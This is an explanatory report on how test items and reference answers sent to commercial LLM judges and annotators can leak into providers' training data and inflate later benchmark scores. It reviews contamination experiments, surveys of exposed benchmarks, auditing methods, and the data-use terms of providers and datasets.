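# Test-data leakage from commercial language models used as judges or annotators, and the case for open-weight evaluators

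## How test data leaks through a model that judges or labels

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that writes text in response to instructions. Researchers can use one as a judge or an annotator. An LLM judge scores or compares the outputs of other systems, for example by marking a chatbot's answer to an exam question. An LLM annotator labels data, in place of human coders or alongside them. It might label a parliamentary speech "about trade" or "not about trade". This report calls both evaluators where the difference does not matter. Many evaluators run on a company's servers, so researchers who use one send the company the material to be graded or labeled. If that material belongs to a test, the questions and often the answers leave the research team's control and may reach the training data of models that researchers later measure with the same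 test.

LLM judges began as a substitute for human graders. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which established the method, compared them with 58 expert-level human labelers, mostly graduate students, on six models' answers to 80 questions. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human experts 85% of the time, slightly more often than the experts agreed with one another (81%). *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,334 conference papers on text generation. Fewer than 1% used an LLM judge before 2023, and 46% did in 2025, while the share with human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%. Papers with an LLM judge were still somewhat more likely than others to report human evaluation, so LLM judges were not simply replacing human ones.

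Much of the appeal of LLM annotators is their low cost. To find their 3,334 papers, Yang and colleagues had LLMs read the full text of 14,171, for about 50 dollars in all. The 11 researchers who checked the main results by hand covered 110 papers. Quality is also less of an obstacle than it was. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) gave 13 LLMs and three human coders the same texts from 14 political science studies. Apart from one older, weaker model, the LLMs agreed with the humans about as often as the humans agreed with each other.

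A held-out test set is valuable only because developers keep its items out of training, so that a score on it measures performance on unseen material. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning through every question and the other after seeing the answer key. A model has the second student's advantage when its training data contains test material, which is called contamination. Angulo and colleagues write that holding a test set back prevents the most direct form of contamination "provided the dataset remains isolated", and sending test items to an outside judge ends that isolation.

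Whether test data leave a team's own machines depends on where the model runs. A commercial model here means one that people can reach only through its owner's service, because the owner keeps the weights (the numbers that training produced) secret. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, whether or not its training data are public, but the test data stay in-house only if they do run it there. Yang and colleagues used only open-weight annotators, but ran them through the APIs (interfaces through which one program calls another) of DeepSeek and of a hosting company, Novita. This did no harm because their material was published papers, but a team that did the same with a secret test set would have disclosed it to two companies.

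### What a request contains

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually complete example of a judging request. In the study, 26 LLM judges, including Claude, Gemini and GPT models, graded essays on questions in the style of the Thai bar exam. Each request contained the question, a candidate's essay, the gold answer written by the examiners, the rubric, and instructions to pick a tier and then a score within that tier's range. A gold answer is a reference answer, meaning the correct or model answer stored with a test item. When the answer is a category, researchers call it the gold label. The rubric, or rules for awarding marks, was the Bar Council's official regulation, which has eight tiers from unusable to very good reasoning.

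A model needs far less information to take a test than to grade it. In *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of 2,500 very hard questions from nearly 1,000 experts, the tested model receives the question and a short instruction to give an explanation, an answer and a confidence figure. The judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, receives the question, the tested model's response and the correct answer, and is told to check whether the answers match without attempting the problem itself. The company whose model grades the exam therefore receives the answer key, which a company whose model only takes the exam does not.

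*Humanity's Last Exam* also used a model as a judge before its questions had been selected. Before a question could be accepted, its contributor had to try it on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and a GPT-4o judge compared the models' replies with the contributor's answer. Contributors made more than 70,000 such attempts. These must also have included the questions that the organisers later held back as a private set to detect models that had overfitted to the public one.

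Some judges work without an answer key. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), the judge receives a question and two answers and picks the better one. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) uses an instruction, one response and a rubric. Where correctness matters, researchers have good reason to send the judge more. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) describe an assistant that retrieved three passages on the cost of adding a second floor to a house, then replied that the passages did not settle the cost. A judge given only the reply found no error in three runs. When it was also given the passages, it pointed to the price range in the first passage.

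Across seven datasets, Kumar and colleagues found that what they showed the judge mattered more than which judge they used. In one test of error-finding, their most capable judge scored 0.217 without the source text on F1, a measure that combines errors found with false alarms avoided, while a mid-tier judge with the source scored 0.336. A reference answer helped on questions with a single right answer. But on news summaries, where many different versions are acceptable, adding a correct reference summary to the article wiped out most of the precision gained from the article. With only the most relevant 11% of the source, judges still found 98% of the errors they found with all of it. Evaluators therefore have a real reason to include more material in their requests, but these results don't justify sending everything available.

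An annotation request has a different shape. It carries the raw text and the codebook, the document that defines the categories and lays down how to apply them. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, report that social scientists use codebooks almost universally when they code political texts. Nakamura and colleagues built theirs from seven parts:

- a role for the model
- a definition of the topic
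- a description of the paper and its data
- definitions of the categories
- classification rules
- the wording of the labels
- instructions to reason step by step

When a model labels text, the label is normally its output, so the provider does not receive the human coders' answer. The provider can store the text, careful instructions for classifying it, and its own model's guess. However, *Towards Human-Level Text Coding with LLMs* (2023) found that LLM annotators work best when the codebook includes some labelled examples, and each of these gives the provider a text with its gold label.

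### How the requests add up

Exposure means sending test material to anyone outside the research team, whatever they then do with it. Even a small test can create a lot of exposure. Suppose a team wants to compare 10 systems on 500 items, each with a reference answer. Grading every system's answer to every item takes 500 × 10 = 5,000 calls to the judge and sends each reference answer out 10 times. Teams usually grade more than once. If this team repeats the whole comparison in each of six rounds of development, it makes 30,000 calls and sends each reference answer out 60 times.

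Other designs require even more calls. Ten systems form 45 pairs, so a judge that compares answers two at a time needs 22,500 calls in a single round. Some researchers also repeat each judgment to average out noise. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* collected 30 ratings from each of two judges for each of 1,000 responses, or 60,000 in all.

The number of exposed items stays at 500 however many calls the team makes. Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* that the loss happens at the first use, when data that a closed model could not have known "ceases to be unknown". Later calls add copies that a provider might not catch by removing exact duplicates before training, because each request combines the same question and reference answer with a different system's response.

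### From the request to a later model

A team might use a commercial model to judge answers to question 17 of a law exam that has been kept private. The team's script sends the provider a single prompt containing the question, a system's answer, the reference answer and the rubric. The provider's servers run the judge and return a verdict, and they may also log both the prompt and the verdict. If the terms of service allow it, the provider may later use the log in training data. When the provider releases a new model months later and another team tests it on question 17, the score may reflect memory of the item as well as skill at law.

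Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024), in *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, named this route indirect data leaking, meaning contamination that comes from people using a model rather than from text collected on the web. According to Aiyappa, An and colleagues (2023), in *Can we trust the evaluation on ChatGPT?*, OpenAI has already trained on logged prompts, using those submitted to its API at three stages of building ChatGPT. First, hired annotators wrote ideal replies to some prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned the model on those replies. Next, annotators ranked several model replies to other prompts, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model to predict human preferences. Finally, OpenAI trained the first model further on its replies to more prompts, using the second model's scores as rewards.

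Test data sent to a commercial model is no longer automatically available for training. OpenAI began to exclude certain API traffic from training on 1 March 2023. For that reason, the survey of leaked benchmarks by Balloccu and colleagues counted only papers that had used the ChatGPT website, and *Prompting Techniques for Secure Code Generation* (2024) concluded that a study run wholly through the API carried no risk of indirect leakage. That conclusion holds only if the terms covering the particular account rule out training, so those terms need checking case by case. Jacovi and colleagues chose a stricter rule, which treats data as compromised if a provider could be training on it. This rule is a precaution for when the provider's practice is unknown and does not show that any provider trained on the data, so exposure should not be reported as contamination.

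A provider that tries to avoid training on test data can only partly succeed because, as Jacovi and colleagues point out, a company that receives an unpublished test has no way to know that it is one. Balloccu and colleagues add that researchers surround test items with instructions, shorten them or deliberately alter them, so a search for exact matches with known benchmarks would miss many. They also argue that a question with instructions for answering it can be useful training material even without the answer. They describe sending the answer too, as researchers do with the many LLM judges that score outputs against a reference, as "the worst possible case of data leaking".

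This leakage harms later tests of the provider's models, including models that had no part in the grading. Jacovi and colleagues extend the concern to models that other developers train on the provider's outputs. Comparisons between companies suffer most, because the company that supplied the judge may have had the answer key when its rivals did not. The judge's current verdicts are unaffected, because its weights stay fixed while it processes a request and it carries nothing from grading question 17 into the next call. If the ten systems in the example come from other developers, the team's results are as sound as the judge.

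How much a team can lose through a leak depends on what was secret beforehand. The Thai examiners wrote their questions and gold answers before anyone sat the exam, so the material could not have been in any model's training data before then. Akarajaradwong and colleagues later published the questions and gold answers with the graded essays, where any web crawler could reach them. The judge's log is only one of several ways a test can leak once its answer key is public, but it may be the only way if the owners mean to use the test privately for years.

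### Two other problems that look similar

Leaking test data to a judge's provider is easy to confuse with using a judge that was already trained on the test. In the second case, the data entered the judge's training earlier, from a public or private source, and the judge may grade an item it has memorized differently from a new one. Using a downloaded model does not prevent this. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, on 20 benchmarks. When shown a few test examples, some of the models wrote out other examples from the same benchmark, complete with options and answers, that appeared nowhere in the input.

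A judge can also be related to the system it grades, for instance because that system was trained on the judge's outputs. The resulting bias, which researchers call preference leakage, can arise even if no test item has left the organization and neither model has seen the test before. A team that moves its grading from a commercial service to an open-weight model on its own machines stops sending test items to the provider. It still has to check what the new judge was trained on and whether any of the ten systems was derived from that judge.

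## How exposure inflates scores, and how much has been recorded

If a company trains a later model on leaked test items, the model's score on that test will probably rise. The size of the rise depends on how much of the test leaked and on how much better the model does on items it has seen. Let *a* be the model's accuracy on items it has never seen, *b* its accuracy on leaked items, and *f* the share of the test that leaked. The observed score is then

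(1 − f)a + fb = a + f(b − a)

and the inflation is f(b − a). The formula assumes that the leaked items are about as hard as the others.

Suppose a test has 500 items and the model's true accuracy is 0.60. A fifth of the items have leaked (f = 0.20), and the model's accuracy on those is 0.90. It gets 240 of the 400 clean items and 90 of the 100 leaked ones right, for a score of 330/500, or 0.66. The standard error, which is the typical error due to the choice of questions, is √(0.60 × 0.40 / 500), or about 0.022, so the leak has raised the score by about 2.7 standard errors. A rival with a true accuracy of 0.64 should lead by four points but now trails by two. That lead disappears once f reaches 0.04 / 0.30, or about 67 of the 500 items.

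Lengthening the test to 5,000 items, with a fifth of them leaked, reduces the standard error to 0.007 but leaves the inflation at six points, so the researchers would report the wrong figure with more confidence. Many researchers do not estimate even the sampling error. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

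A team that grades a whole test with a commercial judge exposes every item to the provider. The fraction of items the provider then trains on, f, is 0 if it uses none of those requests and 1 if it uses all of them. When f is 1, the observed score is b, the model's score on items it was trained on. Outsiders seldom know f, or what b would be for a particular commercial model.

### Why rankings suffer more than scores

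Leaks through a judge mainly benefit one company's models. Uneven leakage can change a leaderboard's ranking, whereas an equal gain for every model would only inflate the scores. When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gave no credit for items that open-weight base models could recite, the highest-scoring of four models fell from 85.17 to 68.55 and into last place.

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, shows how unequal access to test material can be. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The prompts reach the companies as API calls, just as judging requests do. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) estimated in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 41 fully open-source models together had received 8.9%.

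To measure the effect of such data, Singh and colleagues took a model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and fine-tuned, or further trained, three versions of it. Arena data made up 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples. They compared each version with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, using GPT-4o as the judge. The win rate rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then to 49.9%. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test unrelated to the Arena, the three versions scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the extra Arena data had not made the model better in general.

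This experiment measured the benefit of training on prompts similar to those in the test, which is a weaker advantage than having the test itself. However, 7.3% of the Arena prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. Singh and colleagues think companies probably use the data, but they infer this from the commercial stakes and did not observe it. Several of them work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

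### What a provider can learn without the answers

Prompts without gold labels or reference answers can still help a later model. Balloccu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models improved at a task after fine-tuning on text from the same field that came with instructions but no correct labels. Aiyappa and colleagues note that an annotator hired by OpenAI might also have received a test item and filled in the missing label correctly.

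Training on test questions can raise a model's score even without the true answers, because the model can supply its own. In *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a model answers each test question 64 times. Training provisionally treats the most common answer as correct and rewards the model for giving it. This raised a small Qwen model's accuracy from 12.9% to 40.2% on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, another set of mathematics problems. Training on the test with the true answers did only slightly better.

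Some of that gain was real skill, since a model that trained on one of the benchmarks also improved on the others. The method can also fail. The same Qwen model fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies two causes of wrong provisional answers. The model's most common answer may be false, or a small sample of its answers may happen to favor a less common one. Zuo and colleagues also deliberately trained on each small test many times. A provider with the same questions scattered among millions of logged requests would have no obvious reason to do that.

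Reference answers make the provider's task much easier. Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, measured the difference in machine translation, where each test item has a source sentence and a reference translation. They removed the roughly 10% of test items that were already in their training data, and trained clean models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They then copied the partly trained models and continued training the copies with test items mixed in, under 42 conditions for each size.

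Training on source sentences together with their translations raised the larger model's score by as much as 30 points on BLEU, a 100-point scale of overlap with the reference translation, and the smaller model's by up to about 9. Training on either alone produced small and inconsistent changes. To check whether the models had improved at translation in general, Kocyigit and colleagues also tested them on the following year's items, which they had kept out of training. The average gain was up to 26 points larger on the leaked items than on the new ones, so most of the gain on the leaked items came from memorization.

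These results explain why Balloccu and colleagues worry most about reference answers and labeled examples. A reference-based judging request puts the question next to its answer, much like the most damaging condition in the translation study. Labeled examples in an annotation prompt may be worse, because they often have the same layout as the test, and Kocyigit and colleagues found the largest inflation when the training text used the test's own format. Splitting each pair into two separate texts reduced the inflation, but the model still gained more than it did from the translations alone.

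Whether unlabeled test items help a later model depends heavily on what the provider does with them. Kocyigit and colleagues found that source sentences did little harm, but their models merely read the sentences among billions of words of other text. In *TTRL*, Zuo and colleagues' model made large gains from unlabeled questions because it practiced answering them and received a reward each time it agreed with the majority.

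### Size, repetition and forgetting

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, provide realistic values for a and b. They trained models from scratch on web text, added questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks to that text a set number of times, and held back 10,000 other questions for comparison. They trained each model on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently. The table shows percentage accuracy on unseen questions (a) and on questions that appeared in the training data 4, 12 or 144 times (b).

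| Parameters | Unseen | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

The 30-point difference between a and b in the 500-item example is about what the largest of these models gained from 12 copies. With four copies the difference is 15.5 points, so leaking a fifth of the test would add about three points to the score. Bordt and colleagues estimate that a single copy adds up to three points on the leaked questions, which would raise the overall score by at most 0.6 points if a fifth of the test had leaked.

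Repetition matters when a model is used as a judge because a team may send it the same reference answer dozens of times. If the provider trained a later model on all those requests, each answer would appear in the training data far more than 12 times. The provider might equally train on a small sample or filter out near-copies.

Longer training reduces the advantage from leaked questions. Bordt and colleagues found that 12 copies gave their smallest model an 18-point advantage after 40 tokens per parameter, but no measurable advantage after 300. In another run, they added the leaked questions early and then trained on fresh text. After another 100 tokens per parameter, even questions the model had seen 144 times no longer gave it an advantage. They also added four copies of some benchmarks to the training of a partly trained 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-7B. Accuracy rose by 17 points on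 average, but 87% of that gain disappeared over the next 13% of the remaining training. Many current models train on well over 100 tokens per parameter, so the effects of leaks early in their training may have faded.

*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) confirmed in a replication that models forget much of the leaked data, but not all of it. Questions that appeared 144 times still gave a statistically significant advantage after the same amount of further training. Forgetting was also partial in the translation experiments, where one spike of about 70 BLEU points shrank to about 40 over roughly 100,000 training steps. Test items that Kocyigit and colleagues added late in training had a larger final effect than those they added early, and items spread evenly through training had the largest.

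The effect of exposure on scores also depends on the length of the answer. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 344 million parameters with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test problems from MATH, a benchmark that requires written solutions. With 10 copies or fewer, the models scored hardly better than models trained without the test problems, which could solve almost none of them. At around 100 copies, scores jumped. They fell back to almost zero when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, so the models had memorized solutions without learning any mathematics. The models also recalled long solutions less reliably. Scores are therefore probably easier to inflate on tests that require only a few tokens, such as a category label or a multiple-choice answer, than on tests that require essays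 or proofs.

A leak can leave a trace without changing the score. In the same experiments, a single copy of the test made most models predict its text better than Schaeffer and colleagues estimate a clean model could with unlimited computing power. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) found that later training can turn such a trace into extra points. Kocyigit and Yildirim added five copies of two tests, one in school mathematics and one in Python programming, to the first 2 billion of 25 billion training tokens. By the end of this stage, the contaminated models scored about the same as clean ones. They then trained both groups on practice questions that did not overlap with the tests, and the contaminated models again scored higher, in almost every case by more than two points and in one by four.

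Later fine-tuning on worked solutions raised scores only on the leaked tests. Later reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, gave the contaminated models an advantage on the leaked tests and a smaller one on similar tests that had not leaked, so part of their gain was real. Kocyigit and Yildirim's error bars leave out the variation between training runs, so gaps of two points are uncertain. Schaeffer and colleagues found that fine-tuning on practice questions helped their models when the test had leaked fewer than 10 times, but made heavily contaminated models worse at predicting the test solutions. Later training may therefore restore the effect of a leak that seemed to have faded, though it does not always do so.

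Leaked items can also enter during fine-tuning. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, one trained on 15,000 clean examples and the other on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six benchmarks, for a slightly smaller total. The contaminated version averaged 53.3% on the six benchmarks, against 42.5% for the clean one. A third version, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, averaged 61.2%, so adding the leaked items raised the average more than half as much as using 80 times as much clean data. On one competition set the contaminated version scored 40.0%, up from 21.7%, while on another the score stayed at 77.5%.

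The fine-tuning result is probably a better guide than the early-leak experiments to the effect that training on a judge's logs could have. When OpenAI used customers' prompts to build ChatGPT, it used them in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, after the model had been trained on most of its text. Items added that late are followed by less new data, so their effect is diluted less. Even so, nobody can calculate b for a current commercial model from these studies. The largest contaminated model had 8 billion parameters, no experiment used real judging requests, and a commercial model's greater size and longer training have opposing effects.

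### The 2023 survey of exposed benchmarks

The most thorough count of exposed test data comes from Balloccu and colleagues, who searched for papers that had evaluated OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 in roughly the first year of ChatGPT, from late November 2022 to early October 2023. They found 255 papers and judged 212 relevant, 70 of which had passed peer review. They worked out which teams had used the ChatGPT website, where OpenAI's policy allowed the company to train on conversations.

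Researchers had used the website in 90 of the 212 papers (about 42%), sending OpenAI about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets. For 142 datasets, more than half, over 95% of the items in the relevant portion were exposed, while for 66 it was less than 5%. The nearly complete exposures included the test sets of SAMSum, a collection of dialogues to summarize, and MultiWOZ 2.4, a collection of conversations with a booking assistant. Some teams had written new tests and never published them, so OpenAI was potentially the only other organization with a copy.

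Most of these papers date from before 1 March 2023, when OpenAI opened its ChatGPT API. Other teams kept using the website until September, often because it was free. Users could ask OpenAI not to train on their conversations, but Balloccu and colleagues found no sign that any of the 90 teams had done so.

The survey covers models used as judges in less detail than models being tested. It reports that several teams had sent gold labels, either as examples in the prompt or as references for ChatGPT to score outputs against, but it does not say how many. All four datasets it categorized under evaluation of generated text were in the most heavily exposed group. Using models as judges was still rare in 2023 and has become much more common since, so the survey cannot show how much material judges receive today.

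The total of 4.7 million also depends on generous assumptions. When a paper did not mention taking a sample, Balloccu and colleagues assumed that its authors had submitted the whole dataset. When a paper did not say which part of a dataset it used, they treated the dataset as undivided. Undivided datasets account for 93.8% of the samples, and only 5.6%, or roughly 264,000, came from portions that the papers identified as test or development sets. Submitting an entire dataset through the chat website was plausible because unofficial programs that automated the site appeared soon after its release, and many of the papers mention using them.

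Other factors made the count too low. The survey left out data sent through the API, although OpenAI's policy before March 2023 also allowed training on it. It could not include unpublished experiments or the trial prompts that researchers write before the main run. When several papers used the same dataset, Balloccu and colleagues counted only the largest exposure.

The survey's main limitation is that it measured what OpenAI was free to train on, without examining what OpenAI did train on or whether any score rose as a result. Balloccu and colleagues planned to test the effect on performance in later work. Their figures are good evidence that researchers expose test data on a large scale when a provider's terms permit training, but do not give a value of f for any model.

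### A rise in ChatGPT's scores on an exposed test

Aiyappa and colleagues had already examined SemEval 2016 Task 6, one of the datasets that the survey lists as almost fully exposed. It consists of tweets labeled with the author's stance on a subject, such as Hillary Clinton or the legalization of abortion. In December 2022, another group of researchers reported that ChatGPT was unusually good at this task. Their evaluation had sent the test to OpenAI, which kept updating ChatGPT, so Aiyappa and colleagues could repeat the evaluation to see whether newer versions did better.

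They asked the 30 January 2023 version, and later the 13 February version, the same question about each of 860 tweets. The table gives each version's micro-F1 score out of 100.

| Subject of the tweets | Original study, late 2022 | 30 January 2023 | 13 February 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillary Clinton | 79.5 | 87.8 | 82.9 |
| Feminist movement | 68.4 | 83.2 | 75.9 |
| Legalization of abortion | 58.2 | 72.4 | 65.6 |

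The January version scored 12.5 points higher on average than the original study had reported, and the February version 6.1 points higher. Leakage would produce a rise after exposure, but other explanations fit at least as well. OpenAI may have improved the model between versions. The tweets had been public since 2016, so OpenAI may already have trained the first version of ChatGPT on them.

Two results count against leakage through use. The original study had also exposed a second stance dataset, P-Stance, by testing ChatGPT on it, but the February version improved by less than one point on that dataset. The February version also did worse than the January version on the SemEval tweets, although OpenAI had had more time to train it on users' conversations.

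The method may account for some of the differences. Aiyappa and colleagues entered the January questions by hand, many in the same chat, so earlier tweets may have influenced later answers. In February a program opened a new chat for each tweet. The researchers could not repeat each question to see how much the answers varied, and they took the late-2022 scores from the other group's paper. They suggest that the February version may have lost older material or become less likely to take sides. They conclude that the results neither prove nor disprove leakage, so the case is best treated as a reason to run a proper test.

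### No direct test of a commercial provider

No published study appears to have tested directly whether a commercial provider trained on test items that researchers submitted, though such a test would be easy to design. Researchers could write 500 new questions, send a random half to the provider with the answers, keep the other half secret, and test the provider's next model on all 500. If the model did better on the half they had sent, the obvious explanation would be that the provider had trained on the requests.

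The result might still be hard to interpret. With 250 questions in each half and accuracy near 60%, the standard error of the difference is about 4.4 points. The test would probably miss a gain of two to four points, the size Kocyigit and Yildirim found after five copies. It would also use up the questions, and its result would apply only to one provider, one type of account and one period.

*Behavioral Canaries* (2026) proposes a more sensitive method. The auditor puts a random marker into a document and adds an instruction to the query to insert a particular string of emoji, punctuation or capital letters near the start of the answer if the document contains the marker. A model later trained on such exchanges might learn to produce the string whenever the marker appeared. This would be very unlikely to happen by chance, so a positive result would be much easier to interpret than a small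 rise in accuracy.

Researchers have come closest to a direct test with published books. In *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss tested whether OpenAI's models recognized passages from 34 books that O'Reilly Media sells behind a paywall. GPT-4o scored 82% on a measure where 50% means guessing and 100% means perfectly separating books in the training data from books outside it. This suggests that GPT-4o was trained on non-public text, but it does not show how the text got there, and nothing ties it to users' requests. Tim O'Reilly, one of the three researchers, founded O'Reilly Media.

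*Uncovering the Tells* (2026) describes a way to detect training data from small changes in a model's output. The method rivals several that require full access to the model, but the paper concludes that evidence from outside tests like this one cannot by itself prove that a company trained on specific data. The method also requires the auditor to write the beginning of the model's reply, which some providers no longer allow with newer models. Better models make detection harder, because a model that can work out the right text unaided looks much like one that remembers it.

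The clearest evidence that a provider has trained on users' prompts is OpenAI's own statement, quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, that it fine-tuned GPT-3 on customers' prompts, using its labelers' answers and rankings. A footnote limited this to prompts entered in the Playground, a web page for trying out models, and to an early version of the system. Willison was asking whether the model might repeat private data to other users, and he saw little risk because the prompts went to human labelers and were not used as raw training text. The same process is more worrying for a test set, because the labelers add answers to the questions.

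OpenAI's statement does not show that any of those prompts were test items, and it does not cover what OpenAI or its competitors do with requests now. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) notes that providers control both the training and most of the evidence about it, so users have to rely on their assurances. The paper offers an auditing method that needs no cooperation from the provider, but tests it only on public models and data. For now, a research team that wants to know whether its requests may become training data has to start with the provider's written terms.

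## Checking whether the provider may train on the data

Whether a provider may train on test data depends more on the account used to send it than on the model that processes it. A provider may be allowed to train on a test item sent through its chat website but not on the same item sent through its paid API. How much this matters depends on the dataset, so a team should classify its data before comparing providers' terms.

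### Four kinds of dataset

Some tests, like the SemEval tweets, are public along with their labels, so any company could already have trained on them. Sending such a test to an LLM judge adds little risk of leakage, though the request may give the provider a copy in the test's own format, and copies in that format inflate scores the most.

For other tests, the organizers publish the questions and keep the labels secret so that they can score entries themselves. A judging request that includes reference answers reveals those labels to the provider, while a request that contains only the public questions reveals nothing secret.

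In a fully private test, neither the questions nor the answers are public. *Humanity's Last Exam* held back a set of this kind. Running a commercial model as the judge even once can give its provider the only copy outside the team. If the team later loses confidence in the test, it has to write new items, because it cannot show that the old ones never reached a training set.

Confidential human data are records about people, such as patient notes or interview transcripts. Sharing them with a provider can break a promise to those people even if the provider deletes them immediately and never trains on them. A dataset can be both confidential data and a private test, such as exam questions written from hospital notes, in which case the stricter rules should apply.

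### Data-use agreements and ethics approval

Some datasets come with an agreement that prohibits sharing the data with a model provider, whatever the provider's terms are. PhysioNet, a repository of medical research data, distributes MIMIC, a family of databases of hospital records. To get access, researchers must accept a data use agreement that includes the promise "I will not share access to PhysioNet restricted data with anyone else."

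PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) states that sending the data through an API counts as sharing. The rule also covers datasets derived from MIMIC, including benchmarks built from the hospital notes. PhysioNet strongly recommends running models locally, but says that if researchers use a cloud service, the provider must not keep the data, train on them or let people review them. These conditions are hard to reconcile with a ban on sending the data through APIs, so a team that wants to rely on them should ask PhysioNet for written confirmation.

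PhysioNet's advice has become stricter. Its *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) suggested Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service if researchers opted out of human review. The 2025 version endorses no platform and warns that even a service with zero data retention, under which the provider keeps no prompts or outputs after processing a request, may be inadequate because of internal logging or caching. PhysioNet tells researchers not to use a service if they cannot verify how it handles data, so a provider's promise not to train on MIMIC data is not enough.

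Ethics approval can impose a similar limit. An ethics committee approves a specific plan for handling the data, and participants consent to specific uses. If the research team promised in the consent form that only its members would read the interviews, sending them to an LLM annotator goes beyond what participants agreed to, even if the contract rules out training. The team would need to ask the committee about an amendment before sending any of them.

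The providers leave this responsibility with the customer. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, customers guarantee that they have all the rights and permissions needed to submit their inputs, and they agree to defend Anthropic against third-party claims about those inputs. A researcher who breaks a data-use agreement by submitting data to the provider may therefore break the provider's contract too.

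### Consumer chat

Chat websites and apps for individuals carry the highest risk. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out, and opting out protects only new conversations. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), while a setting called Keep Activity is on, Google may train on chats and uploaded files, and human reviewers read some of the chats. The reviewers also suggest better responses, which Google uses to improve its models. A reviewer could therefore write the answer to a test question that a researcher sent without one, much as OpenAI's labelers once wrote answers to customers' prompts.

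Anthropic was more restrictive until 2025. Its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2024) ruled out training on users' non-public material, except for feedback and conversations flagged for safety review. In August 2025 the company announced that it would train on consumer chats if users allowed it. *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave existing users until 8 October to choose, and the change applied to the paid Pro and Max plans as well as the Free plan.

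The design of that choice made it easy to agree by accident. *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts* (The Verge, 2025) describes a pop-up with a large "Accept" button and, in smaller print below it, a training switch already set to "On". *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) classes the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out consent. The change applies to new chats and to old ones that a user resumes, so a researcher who reopens a 2024 conversation about a private test may make that conversation available for training.

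Sending feedback can let a provider train on chats that an opt-out would otherwise protect. If a ChatGPT user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) contain a similar exception. When a Gemini user with Keep Activity off sends feedback, Google collects the last 24 hours of that user's chats, including uploads, and may use them to develop its machine-learning technologies. A researcher who pastes in 40 test items in the morning and sends feedback on an unrelated answer that afternoon could give Google all 40.

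### Free and discounted use of an API

Google's right to train on data sent through its Gemini API depends on billing. Under the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), Google may use prompts and responses from unpaid use to develop its products and machine-learning technologies, and human reviewers may read and annotate them. Access counts as paid only if it goes through a cloud project with an active billing account. Google may therefore train on test items that a student sends with a free key, but not on the same items sent with a supervisor's billed key.

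In the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, Google applies its paid-use data rules to unpaid use as well. Free use of Google AI Studio, the company's website for trying out its models, counts as paid if the account has access to a billed project or is a Workspace enterprise account.

OpenAI does not train on API traffic by default, but it offers free daily tokens to eligible organizations that share their traffic for training, according to *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*. Organizations in the higher usage tiers get up to 1 million tokens a day across a group of larger models and up to 10 million across a group of smaller ones. The limits for the two lowest tiers are 250,000 and 2.5 million.

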